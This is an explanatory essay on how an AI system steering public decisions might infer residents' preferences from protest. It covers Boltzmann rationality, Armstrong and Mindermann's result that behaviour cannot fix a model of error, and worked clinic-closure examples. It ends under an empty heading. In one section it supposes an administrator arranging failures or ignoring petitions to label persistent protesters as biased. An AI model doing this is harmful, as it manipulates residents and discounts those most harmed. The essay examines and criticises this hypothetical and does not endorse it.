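# How a model of human error decides whether an AI administrator counts protest as evidence

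## What an AI administrator infers from protest, and why it needs a model of error

An AI administrator is an AI system that makes or steers public decisions and revises its estimate of what people want based on how they behave. That behaviour includes protest, which here means any public act of objection to a decision, from a written complaint to a march or a refusal to comply. A protest can be evidence that a decision hurts someone, but how much evidence it provides depends on an assumption about how often and in what ways people act against their own interests. Someone has to build that assumption into the system beforehand.

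The methods for this kind of inference come from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program infers a goal from the behaviour it observes. Much of the research concerns robots that learn from the people around them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) also had larger uses in mind, including planning cities and evaluating policies.

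### AI in government at the end of 2026

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence to Diella, a chatbot that had helped citizens use the government's online portal. Its field was public procurement. A year later the head of the Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). Opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the decrees behind the appointment. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reports that the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026, on grounds of standing and jurisdiction. In its full reasons, released in November, the court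 described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality or capacity to act independently, and it placed responsibility for any use of AI on the public body or official who holds the legal power, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

The United Arab Emirates plans to go further. In April 2026 the government announced that it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out chains of tasks without step-by-step human direction. A report by the state news agency WAM, *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), quotes the prime minister on "autonomous execution and decision-making". In September he unveiled a Cabinet AI Advisor, a set of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and laws, recommend decisions to ministers and monitor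 how ministries carry them out, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026).

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy that keeps the 50% target. Government operations are to move to models "supported by Agentic AI", according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), which is softer wording than in April. Two days later the government named 17 partners for the shared technical platform, as Gokulan (2026) reported in *UAE's next AI leap*. The first phase of the project was spent training staff and choosing which services to convert, according to Novinata.bg's *ОАЕ разширяват използването на Agentic AI в държавното управление*. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer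 at the lender Reem Finance, considers 50% achievable if the figure counts AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many users. He adds that problems of trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

These systems meet at most the first half of the definition of an AI administrator, because they steer public decisions or may come to do so. None of the announcements and rulings above mentions a system that uses residents' protests to infer what they want. Albania and the UAE could still have such a system, and other governments have not been checked.

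### Reward functions and planners

A person's actions depend on a reward function and a planner, neither of which an observer can see. A reward function describes what the person wants in numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes that serve the person better. A planner is the process, errors included, that turns what the person wants into what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann write the planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R), which is a rule for what the person does in each situation. The observer sees the policy and has to infer R from it.

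This is hard because different pairs of R and p produce the same act. A resident who marches against the closure of a clinic may be harmed by the closure and have a planner that mostly picks sensible acts, or she may benefit from it and have a planner that gets such matters backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the administrator has to assume something about the planner. The human model is the full set of such assumptions: which options people had, how noisily they choose, which biases and beliefs they have, and who influences them.

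A designer can't avoid the problem by assuming that people always do what serves them best, because people make mistakes and the administrator would treat each mistake as evidence of what they want. Suppose a resident signs a petition because she has confused the clinic with another one across town. An administrator with an error-free model would conclude with certainty that the closure harms her. Now suppose she signs on Monday and withdraws her name on Tuesday, though nothing about her situation or her options has changed. Unless she is exactly indifferent, an error-free model gives that sequence a probability of zero whatever she wants, so the administrator can't use it to infer her preferences.

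The second problem also occurs in settings much simpler than a town. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) gives an example of three routes through a maze with two goals. No reward function over the goals would lead a perfect planner to take all three routes, but a planner that looks only a limited number of positions ahead can produce them.

So the administrator needs some model of error, but there is a risk that the same allowance that explains a mistaken petition can also be used to dismiss a sincere one as error.

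### The Boltzmann model

The usual way to allow for error is the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality. It makes the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × its value), where exp is the exponential function. Dividing by the total over all the options turns these quantities into probabilities:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over every option in the choice set

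The choice set is the list of options that the model assumes the person had. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the option that serves them best. At β = 0, every option is equally likely. As β grows, the person becomes more likely to pick the best option. Some papers use the reverse convention, in which a higher number means more noise, so an auditor should check which one a system follows.

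The model is appealing partly because a single number, β, covers the whole range from completely random choice to perfect choice, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out. The model can also be derived from simple assumptions. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) consider a person who settles for good enough, so that the value of their choices is on average within some margin ε of the best available. If that is all one knows about the person, the Boltzmann formula is the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that adds the least further information. A wider margin gives a lower β. Other researchers reach the same formula by assuming that a person has to spend energy deliberating to find out which option is best.

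The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a version of the formula in 1959, and it is now common in psychology, economics and AI. Armstrong and Mindermann write that noisy rationality explains human behaviour better on various data sets and has mostly replaced an earlier family of methods.

The formula's most useful property for interpreting protest is that it covers acts that nobody meant as feedback. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a person who can either switch off a robot, which keeps it where it is, or do nothing, which lets it do whatever it was about to do. If the person switches it off, the robot can infer that they prefer it to stay where it is. Choosing between protesting and staying home is similar, except that an off switch stops the robot, while a protest may achieve nothing. Whoever specifies the human model therefore has to state what protesting is worth to the protester.

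The Boltzmann model is weak because it assumes that errors are random and become rarer as the stakes rise, whereas human errors often run in one direction. Armstrong and Mindermann list loss aversion, inconsistency over time, forgetfulness and false beliefs, and they note that a method that assumes only noise goes wrong when people repeat the same mistake. Estimating β from data helps, but *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found, using simulated biases, that a well-chosen β cannot always stand in for a systematic bias. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the general point that if a model cannot explain people's behavior when their reward function is known, it cannot be used to infer an unknown reward function from their behavior.

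*Human irrationality* (2021) measured the damage in simulations of people with various known irrationalities. One version of the inference used the correct model of each irrationality, and another always assumed Boltzmann choice. The loss from using the wrong model was far greater than any difference the irrationalities themselves made. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond the few steps they can foresee. The Boltzmann version infers that the nearby reward must be worth almost as much as the distant one. These were artificial decision problems and a simulated driving task, so the size of the loss does not carry over to residents and clinics, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the Boltzmann default is harmless.

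### The clinic case

An invented case shows how the formula applies to a protest. An AI administrator plans to close a clinic. It starts with a probability of 0.20 that the closure harms residents (odds of 1 to 4) and 0.80 that it helps them. A resident can protest or stay home. In the human model, staying home has a value of 0 for her, and protesting has a value of +1 if the closure harms her and −1 if it helps her. The administrator will drop the closure if its probability of harm rises above 0.50. One resident then protests.

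The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of that protest under each possibility:

P(protest if the closure harms) = e^β / (e^β + 1)

P(protest if the closure helps) = e^−β / (e^−β + 1) = 1 / (e^β + 1)

Dividing the probability of the protest if the decision harms people by its probability if the decision helps them gives e^β, the likelihood ratio of the protest.

The administrator then applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In the version that Jeon and colleagues use, the new probability of a reward function is its old probability, times the probability of the observed choice under that reward function, times a constant that makes everything sum to 1. With only two possibilities, odds are easier to handle. Writing the rule once for harm and once for help, and dividing, makes the constant cancel:

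odds of harm after the protest = odds of harm before the protest × likelihood ratio

In the clinic case the odds after the protest are therefore e^β / 4. With β = 1.8 the likelihood ratio is 6.05, the odds become about 1.5 to 1, and the probability of harm rises from 0.20 to 0.60, so the administrator drops the closure. With β = 0.2, the same protest from the same resident, made for the same reasons, has a likelihood ratio of 1.22. The probability rises only to 0.23, and the administrator goes ahead with the closure.

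| β | Chance that a resident picks the option that serves her better | Likelihood ratio of a protest | Probability of harm after one protest | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.20 | goes ahead |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1.22 | 0.23 | goes ahead |
| 1 | 73% | 2.72 | 0.40 | goes ahead |
| ln 4 (about 1.39) | 80% | 4 | 0.50 | at the threshold |
| 1.8 | 86% | 6.05 | 0.60 | dropped |
| 10 | above 99.9% | about 22,000 | above 0.99 | dropped |

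The threshold is e^β = 4, because the protest has to outweigh starting odds of 1 to 4. A single protest can therefore stop the closure only if the administrator assumes that residents choose correctly more than four times in five.

The last row and the row for β = 1 correspond to assumptions in published work. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* uses β = 1 as its default for comparison, and *Human irrationality* uses β = 10. Neither paper presents its figure as a measurement of the public. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because the formula uses only the product of β and the values, so doubling the stakes has the same effect as doubling β. But a designer who copied either figure into the clinic case, where the values are +1 and −1, would be deciding whether the closure goes ahead.

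Several protests can provide more evidence than one. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of separate acts, which is correct if the acts are independent of one another once the reward function is fixed. On that assumption, and ignoring the people who stayed home, seven protests at β = 0.2 would raise the probability of harm to just above one half. If the seven residents all copied a neighbour, multiplying would overstate the evidence from their protests.

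### When a protest is explained away

A protest is explained away when the human model makes it about as likely under help as under harm, so that its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Protest can be very common or very rare under the model and still carry weight, provided that harm makes it much more probable than help does. At a ratio of exactly 1, the protest leaves the odds unchanged, and the administrator proceeds as if nobody had objected.

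Sometimes the administrator is right not to count protest as evidence. If a property developer pays people to demonstrate for the clinic, and would have paid them regardless of how the closure affected residents, their presence is not evidence of harm. An administrator that changed course for every such demonstration would serve whoever could afford to stage one.

A model of error usually produces a ratio near 1 in one of three ways. It can attribute the protest to noise, with a β so low that residents protest almost at random. It can attribute it to bias, a systematic error such as attachment to whatever already exists, which would lead people to oppose the closure even if it helped them. Or it can attribute it to manipulation, such as a campaign or false rumour that would have brought people out whether or not the closure helped them.

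If an AI administrator's model attributes protest to bias or manipulation, a protest can provide almost no evidence of harm, even if residents' behavior is far from random in the model. Suppose a resident's probability of protesting in the model is 0.90 if the closure harms her and 0.85 if it helps her, because the same campaign reaches her either way. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so her protest raises the administrator's estimate of the probability of harm from 0.20 to 0.21.

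## Why behaviour alone cannot settle the model of error

An AI administrator cannot learn how people err just by watching them, however much data it has. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for the easiest possible case, in which the observer already knows a person's complete policy and exactly how the world responds to each act. Watching for longer would teach the observer nothing, because it can already predict everything the person does. Its only remaining task is to split the policy into a reward function and a planner, and the policy does not determine the split.

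### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner p and a reward function R *compatible* with a policy π if applying p to R produces π, written p(R) = π. Their Theorem 1 states that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. This planner works for any R, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

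The protesting resident may therefore be sensible and want the clinic open, or she may want it closed and have a perverse planner, which picks actions that work against her goals. The planner in the proof adds a third possibility, that she protests whatever the administrator does, so her protest is compatible with her wanting anything. The protest is certain under all three accounts.

The rest of her behaviour cannot rule out the perverse account. She eats when she is hungry and catches the right bus to work, but a perverse planner who wanted to go hungry and be late would do the same. Most people would find this explanation absurd because of what they already assume about one another, but the administrator has no such assumptions unless someone supplies them.

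Researchers already knew of three milder ambiguities. The first is harmless: doubling every value in R, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the person's ranking of outcomes and her best choice unchanged. The second disappears if the observer can watch a perfect planner in enough different environments. The third remains even if the observer knows how the person chooses, how the world works and how heavily she discounts the future. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour then fixes the reward function only up to a "potential", an amount that the person gains on entering a situation and gives up on leaving it. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 is worse because observing more environments may not remove it, and the competing reward functions can call for opposite decisions.

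### How costly a wrong guess can be

If the administrator can't tell which reward function is the true one, it might at least look for a decision that is tolerable under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that there is a limit to this, using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. They define the regret of a policy π under a reward function R as the value of the best possible policy minus the value of π. For any policy that the administrator follows:

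largest regret of π over all R ≥ ½ × largest regret of any policy over all R

Whatever policy the administrator chooses, it cannot rule out every reward function under which that policy is at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could make.

In the clinic case, suppose that keeping the clinic is worth +1 to residents and closing it −1, or the reverse. A wrong choice leaves residents 2 worse off than the right one, so the administrator risks a regret of 2 whether it closes the clinic or keeps it open. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 in either case, half the maximum, and no use of the behavioural data can guarantee less.

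The bound describes the worst case and does not predict how well an administrator will do. An administrator with a good reason to exclude some reward functions can do much better than a coin toss, but it can't get that reason from behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When many explanations fit their data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't rule out a planner that gets everything backwards, even though such a planner looks contrived.

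They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs directly from the person's policy. One has a planner that always returns the policy and a reward function of zero. Another has a greedy planner, which takes the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that pays 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. The last reverses both parts of the greedy pair. Separately, they show that anyone can take the true pair, whatever it is, and negate both halves. Applied to the protesting resident, the pairs look like this:

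| Pair | What she wants | How she chooses | What serving her would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pair, if she is sensible | The clinic open | Picks what serves her best | Keeping the clinic |
| Negated pair | The clinic closed | Picks what serves her worst | Closing the clinic |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Follows her policy whatever she wants | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
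| Greedy planner | To do exactly what she does | Picks the highest immediate reward | Anything, since she already has all she wants |
| Anti-greedy planner | Not to do what she does | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Stopping her from protesting |

The proof that the degenerate pairs are simple builds them from the simplest pair compatible with her behaviour. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives the policy. A short piece of code that returns this policy for every input, together with a reward of zero, forms the indifferent pair, which is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs need only slightly different code around the policy. Negating both halves of the true pair also takes very little code, and negating them again restores the original, so the true pair and its negation have nearly the same length.

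How much "slightly" means depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes a million characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages. They call a language c-reasonable if the constructions above never add more than c to the length of a description, but they leave how small c must be to intuition. Even a small gap in length matters. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so a gap of ten bits would favour the pair with the shorter description by about 1,000 to 1. But the theorem doesn't show that the gap would favour the true pair over its negation.

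Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair makes one of the two trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but would still allow hybrids that use one pair in some situations and another elsewhere.

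Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results above, but they only argue for their Conjecture 9, that the pair most people would recognise as reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would actively select a wrong answer. They give three reasons. A reasonable pair has to record the size of every bias in every situation, including why an irrelevant number shifts people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. It also depends on judgements that vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions in a survey. Finally, centuries of work on human rationality have not produced a simple recipe.

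These grounds are weaker than the theorems. Human behaviour is very complicated, so a reasonable pair could be complicated and still be the shortest one that produces it. If people do pursue wants through a biased planner, the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their arguments here as mostly qualitative. Even if the conjecture is false, the result about the negated pair still holds, and in the clinic case that pair turns a reason to keep the clinic into a reason to close it.

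### What the choice of planner does to one protest

Armstrong and Mindermann also put the problem in terms of probability. To work out how likely a policy is under a given reward function, an observer must sum over all planners, weighting each by its prior probability P(p). Without P(p), the observer cannot compute the sum. They compare this with David Hume's point that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra premise. They call the extra premise a *normative assumption*, a belief that observation cannot supply about which wants are likely or what counts as an error.

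Suppose the human model in the clinic case contains three kinds of planner. Sensible residents protest if the closure harms them and stay home if it helps them, perverse residents do the reverse, and indifferent residents protest either way. The probability of a protest is then the sensible share plus the indifferent share if the closure harms residents, and the perverse share plus the indifferent share if it helps them. The likelihood ratio for harm is the first sum divided by the second, so it depends on the share assumed for each kind of planner.

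| Sensible / perverse / indifferent | Likelihood ratio of a protest | Probability of harm after one protest | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 5% / 5% | 9.5 | 0.70 | dropped |
| 60% / 10% / 30% | 2.25 | 0.36 | goes ahead |
| 50% / 50% / 0% | 1 | 0.20 | goes ahead |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 1 | 0.20 | goes ahead |
| 10% / 90% / 0% | 0.11 | 0.03 | goes ahead |

With the shares in the last row, the protest makes the administrator more confident that the closure helps.

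More protests from the same resident do not correct a bad choice of shares. With the shares in the second row, the probability of harm stays at 0.36 even if she protests every week for a year, because every kind of planner that would produce her first protest would also produce the other 51 with certainty. A second protester adds evidence if the model draws each resident's planner independently. Two protests then give a likelihood ratio of about 5.1 and a probability of 0.56, and the administrator drops the closure. If the designer instead treats the shares as uncertainty about human nature in general, with one planner common to everybody, the probability stays at 0.36 however many residents protest.

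### When a biased person and an unbiased one act alike

A perverse planner is an extreme case, but some ordinary biases also leave no trace in behaviour, as Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention*. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed probability that she doesn't know. She keeps a running estimate of each option's success rate, draws a random guess from each estimate, and picks the option with the highest guess. The observer sees her choices but not the outcomes.

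Biechy and colleagues define a *static* bias by two probabilities that don't depend on what the user already believes. She registers a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option whose true success rate is μ then appears to her to succeed at the rate uμ + v(1 − μ). Their Theorem 4.3 compares her with an unbiased user in a different environment where those apparent rates are the true ones. Both users record successes equally often, so they form the same beliefs and make the same choices with the same probabilities, however long the observer watches.

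Suppose residents can use either an old clinic or a new health centre. Visits to the clinic go well 40% of the time and visits to the centre 80% of the time. Biechy and colleagues tested a setting in which people experience 30% of good outcomes and 80% of bad ones as successes (u = 0.30, v = 0.80). Residents with this bias would experience the clinic as succeeding 60% of the time and the centre 40%. An administrator that sees only where people go can't tell them from residents who judge their visits accurately in a town where the clinic really is better. In simulations, two standard classifiers and an estimate of the best possible decision rule were all about 50% accurate at identifying the biased users, the same as guessing.

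A real administrator would probably have medical records as well. A simulated observer that was shown the true outcomes could tell the two kinds of user apart. But records would help in the clinic case only if they capture what residents value about the clinic, which is again an assumption about what residents want.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) states this limit as a general proposition. If two possible worlds produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, and a larger archive doesn't change this. Reliable statements of preference, interventions or justified restrictions on the possible worlds can resolve the ambiguity. A letter of complaint is a statement of preference, and many protests consist of little else, but the administrator has to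 use its model of human error to decide whether such statements are reliable.

### Arranging failures to see who persists

Interventions do work for one important bias. In Biechy and colleagues' model of confirmation bias, a user tends to register failures as successes, and more so as she grows more confident in an option. The bias can leave her permanently stuck with an inferior option. In one simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 rounds.

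To expose the bias, the observer makes the user's favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user notices and gives up on it, while a biased user carries on because she registers the failures as successes. In simulations with strongly biased users who were already confident in the option, if the observer could also force the choice of option, 16 rounds were enough to separate the two types almost completely. If users chose freely, this took 27 rounds, and an unbiased user suffered about 10 arranged failures instead of 16.

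The method can fail completely for static bias. If a resident overlooks some of the health centre's successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), she sees an arranged failure just as an unbiased resident would. Her response therefore can't show whether she is biased. If v is above zero, arranged failures affect the two residents differently, but Biechy and colleagues don't calculate how many would be enough to tell them apart. Their impossibility proof covers only static bias, so they also leave open whether passive observation alone could identify confirmation bias.

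Running the test on residents would mean cancelling appointments at the clinic, or sending patients home untreated, and recording who comes back. Residents who returned would count as biased, and those who switched to the health centre as unbiased. But a resident without a car may return because the clinic is the only one she can reach, and her need would look like a bias in this test.

The administrator could also run the test on protest itself by ignoring petition after petition and seeing who keeps signing. In the model, an unbiased resident learns that petitions achieve nothing and stops. The residents who persisted would count as biased, and the administrator would have grounds to explain their protests away, although they may be the people the closure harms most. A government that ignores petitions for other reasons produces the same data. Even a correct diagnosis of bias would only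 describe how a resident interprets the results of petitioning, not whether the closure harms her.

Biechy and colleagues do not propose anything like this. They consider 16 consecutive failures far too disruptive for real use. They want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes, and evaluations only in low-stakes settings where people have consented. They also warn that persistence may reflect a correct belief. They have tested the method on simulated users that all follow one simple rule, but not on people.

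### Learning the bias where the reward is known

A more benign way to learn how people err is to watch them in tasks where the observer already knows what they want. If the observer knows the reward R and sees the policy, it can work out the planner and then apply that planner to cases where R is unknown. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from sport. Researchers can assume that a server wants to win the game and, with some restrictions on what the server might believe, infer the server's beliefs from the choice of serves.

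If we know a person's bias, it can make her choices better evidence of what she wants. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a person choosing between two rewards that lie near a hole. A realist stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her choice doesn't reveal her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which does reveal it. Similarly, a resident who correctly thinks that petitions are hopeless might not sign one even if the closure harms her. An over-optimistic resident signs if it harms her and not otherwise, so her error makes her signature better evidence of harm.

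Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner in simulation. Their demonstrators moved around small grids containing seven squares with rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a noisy version. One method trained a neural network to learn how a demonstrator plans from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 new examples. Another method, which had no known rewards, started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator. The researchers scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

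| Method | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over 12 demonstrators | Accuracy in predicting a perfect planner's moves in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect choice | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Start from a perfect planner, then learn both | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn both with no starting point | 2.6% | 72.4% |

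Both ways of learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average. But they used a neural network, which only approximates planning and so loses some of the reward. For perfect planners, an exact planning model recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, at least with the networks of the time.

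The last row matters most to an auditor. When nothing tied the planner to rationality, the method predicted a perfect planner's moves better than any other but recovered almost none of what the demonstrators wanted. Accurately predicting who will protest is therefore no evidence that an administrator understands why they protest.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had explained why this should happen in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In his "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered even this problem wide open. A more accurate model of behaviour is better at imitating people, including their mistakes. To do better than imitation, a system has to decide which parts of their behaviour are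 mistakes, and modelling the behaviour more accurately doesn't help it decide. Christiano thought a simple model of error could work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or setting good policies.

There is no task with a known reward for protest. The nearest substitute would be a record of past decisions and their results. Suppose an administrator has data on 20 earlier clinic closures. Residents' health got worse after 10 of them, and residents had protested against 9 of those. Health did not get worse after the other 10, and residents had protested against 8 of those. If harm means worse health, the likelihood ratio of a protest is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.13, and one protest raises the probability of harm in the clinic case only from 0.20 to 0.22.

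Now suppose that the 17 closures with protests were exactly the ones that made journeys to a doctor much longer. If residents mind long journeys, they protested every time they had reason to and never otherwise, so the same records show protest to be a perfect signal. Whoever chose health as the "known" reward decided that protest would count for almost nothing, and checking the model's fit to the records would not reveal this. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns more generally that a model can fit behaviour perfectly with the wrong rewards and then wrongly predict what would happen under a different policy, though economists have identified some predictions that stay correct even when the rewards are wrong.

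The method also assumes that people plan the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. An administrator could perhaps learn from residents' travel data how they misjudge bus times, but it would have no particular reason to think that they misjudge clinic closures in the same way.

### Starting from the assumption that people are roughly rational

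The method that started from a perfect planner needed no known rewards, and Shah and colleagues found that this starting point was crucial to its success. An administrator applying the same approach to protest would presume that people mostly object to things that harm them, and would revise that presumption only where the data conflict with it. This normative assumption excludes the perverse and indifferent planners at the outset, and it is far more plausible than its opposite.

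Knowing that people are roughly rational does not settle how much one protest should count. In the clinic case with Boltzmann choice, a resident who picks the better option 73% of the time and one who picks it 86% of the time are both roughly rational, but the administrator closes the clinic if the first objects and keeps it open if the second does. The administrator may also have far less data for refining its starting point than Shah and colleagues, who had 8,000 demonstrations, because a town may see only one clinic closure in a generation.

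Later work confirms that much depends on the exact form of rationality the designer assumes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with a person who is still learning what is best for her. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, it can generally learn only which act she prefers in each situation. If it assumes Boltzmann choice, it can estimate her whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often she has been in each situation. But a perfectly Boltzmann person would have to know the exact value of every option, so the stronger result depends on a less realistic assumption. Even the weaker result would require residents to face the same decision many times.

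### Borrowing the assumptions people make about each other

People routinely infer one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. A neighbour who sees the resident outside the clinic with a placard will think that she wants it to stay open, and won't consider that she might want it closed and be bad at getting her way. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that, since their theorem applies to people as well as machines, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Designers could give the administrator those assumptions, for instance by having it treat one person's judgement of another's wants as evidence of those wants.

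This is probably the best answer to the theorem, because it rules out the perverse resident for the same reason that everybody else ignores her. It is harder to apply to ordinary protests, which people interpret differently. The officials who planned the closure may think a woman is protesting because she fears change, while her neighbours think it is because she can't drive to the next town. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument. A designer who builds in human judgement of a protest therefore has to choose whose judgement to use.

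Shared assumptions are also easy to rely on without noticing. In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) imagines a person bidding for chocolate whose bids drift towards whatever number she has just heard. She may have a bias, or she may enjoy naming familiar numbers. He then adds a reaction to the words "sweet" and "sour", which could also be a bias or a real pleasure, and finds six combinations of bias and preference that produce identical bids.

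An obvious experiment is to let her choose the number she hears before bidding. If she enjoys matching it, she should pick a low one so that she can match it with a low bid. If she is merely biased, she should pick her own valuation or a random number. Armstrong replies that the experiment works only if the observer already assumes that people want money and use it fairly efficiently. Without such assumptions, the observer can explain any result by supposing that she has another odd pleasure. The same problem arises when a resident still opposes the closure after receiving a leaflet that corrects a false rumour about it. Most people would conclude that the rumour wasn't her reason, but they would be assuming that she read the leaflet, believed it and would have changed her mind if the rumour had been her reason.

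A person's reasoning can help explain a decision when the decision alone does not reveal her motive. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may think she has the better hand and want the money, or think she has the worse hand and want to flatter her opponent by losing. If an observer could read her reasoning and found that she had calculated her odds from the cards, it would conclude that she wanted to win. This still assumes that the parts of her reasoning mean what they appear to mean. A protester's letters and speeches are a partial record of her reasoning, so an administrator that reads them has more evidence than one that only counts protesters, provided its model of humans allows that she means what she says.

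### Why the theorem is no reason to ignore protest

Behaviour alone can't prove that a protest signals harm, but that doesn't justify disregarding the protest. Disregarding it means setting its likelihood ratio to 1, which assumes that residents protest just as readily against closures that help them as against closures that harm them. The theorem supports this assumption no more than it supports the assumption that every protester is right. A ratio near 1 could be justified, but the designer would need evidence for it, such as proof that a developer paid the whole crowd.

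The theorem also applies to silence. A resident who stays home may be content with the closure, or she may be harmed by it and act perversely, and her behaviour fits both accounts equally well. The theorem applies as well to the evidence behind the administrator's closure plan. If the administrator estimated that the closure would probably help because attendance at the clinic was falling, it assumed that people stopped coming for sensible reasons. An auditor can check whether its human model includes the same assumption about the petition. If the administrator treats residents as sensible when they choose a health centre but confused when they sign the petition, it is using two planners for the same people, and the designer should be able to explain why.

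## Specifying what protesters and silent people could have done instead

Even an administrator that treats every resident as sensible has to assume what else each resident could have done. The Boltzmann formula weighs each option against the whole choice set, so adding an option changes the probability of the one a resident chose, even if nobody picks the new one. If the choice set contains only one option, its probability is 1 whatever the resident wants, so her act is no evidence of her preferences.

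### A complaints form that residents could not use

So far, residents in the clinic case could only protest or stay home. Suppose the designer adds an online complaints form and assumes that it gets results. Using it is worth +2 to a resident if the closure harms her and −2 if it helps her, twice the stakes of a protest. The probability of a protest becomes:

P(protest if the closure harms) = e^β / (1 + e^β + e^2β)

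P(protest if the closure helps) = e^−β / (1 + e^−β + e^−2β)

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second fraction by e^2β turns it into the first. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for every value of β, so the protest is not evidence of whether the closure harmed or helped the resident. In this model, a resident harmed by the closure would probably have used the form, and one helped by the closure would probably have stayed home, so both are equally unlikely to protest.

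| Options in the model (β = 1.8) | Likelihood ratio of a protest | Probability of harm after one protest |
|---|---|---|
| Protest, stay home | 6.05 | 0.60 |
| Protest, stay home, form worth +2 or −2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Protest, stay home, form worth +3 or −3 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

If the resident had never heard of the form, or has no internet access, the top row describes her situation and her protest should stop the closure. The same is true if she filled in the form last month and got no reply, because the form is no longer a useful option for her. Her complaint was also evidence: in the model with the +2 form, a complaint has a likelihood ratio of 36.6, enough to raise the probability of harm from 0.20 to 0.90. An administrator that doesn't connect her complaint to her protest would treat her as someone who never bothered to complain.

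### What simulations found about wrong choice sets

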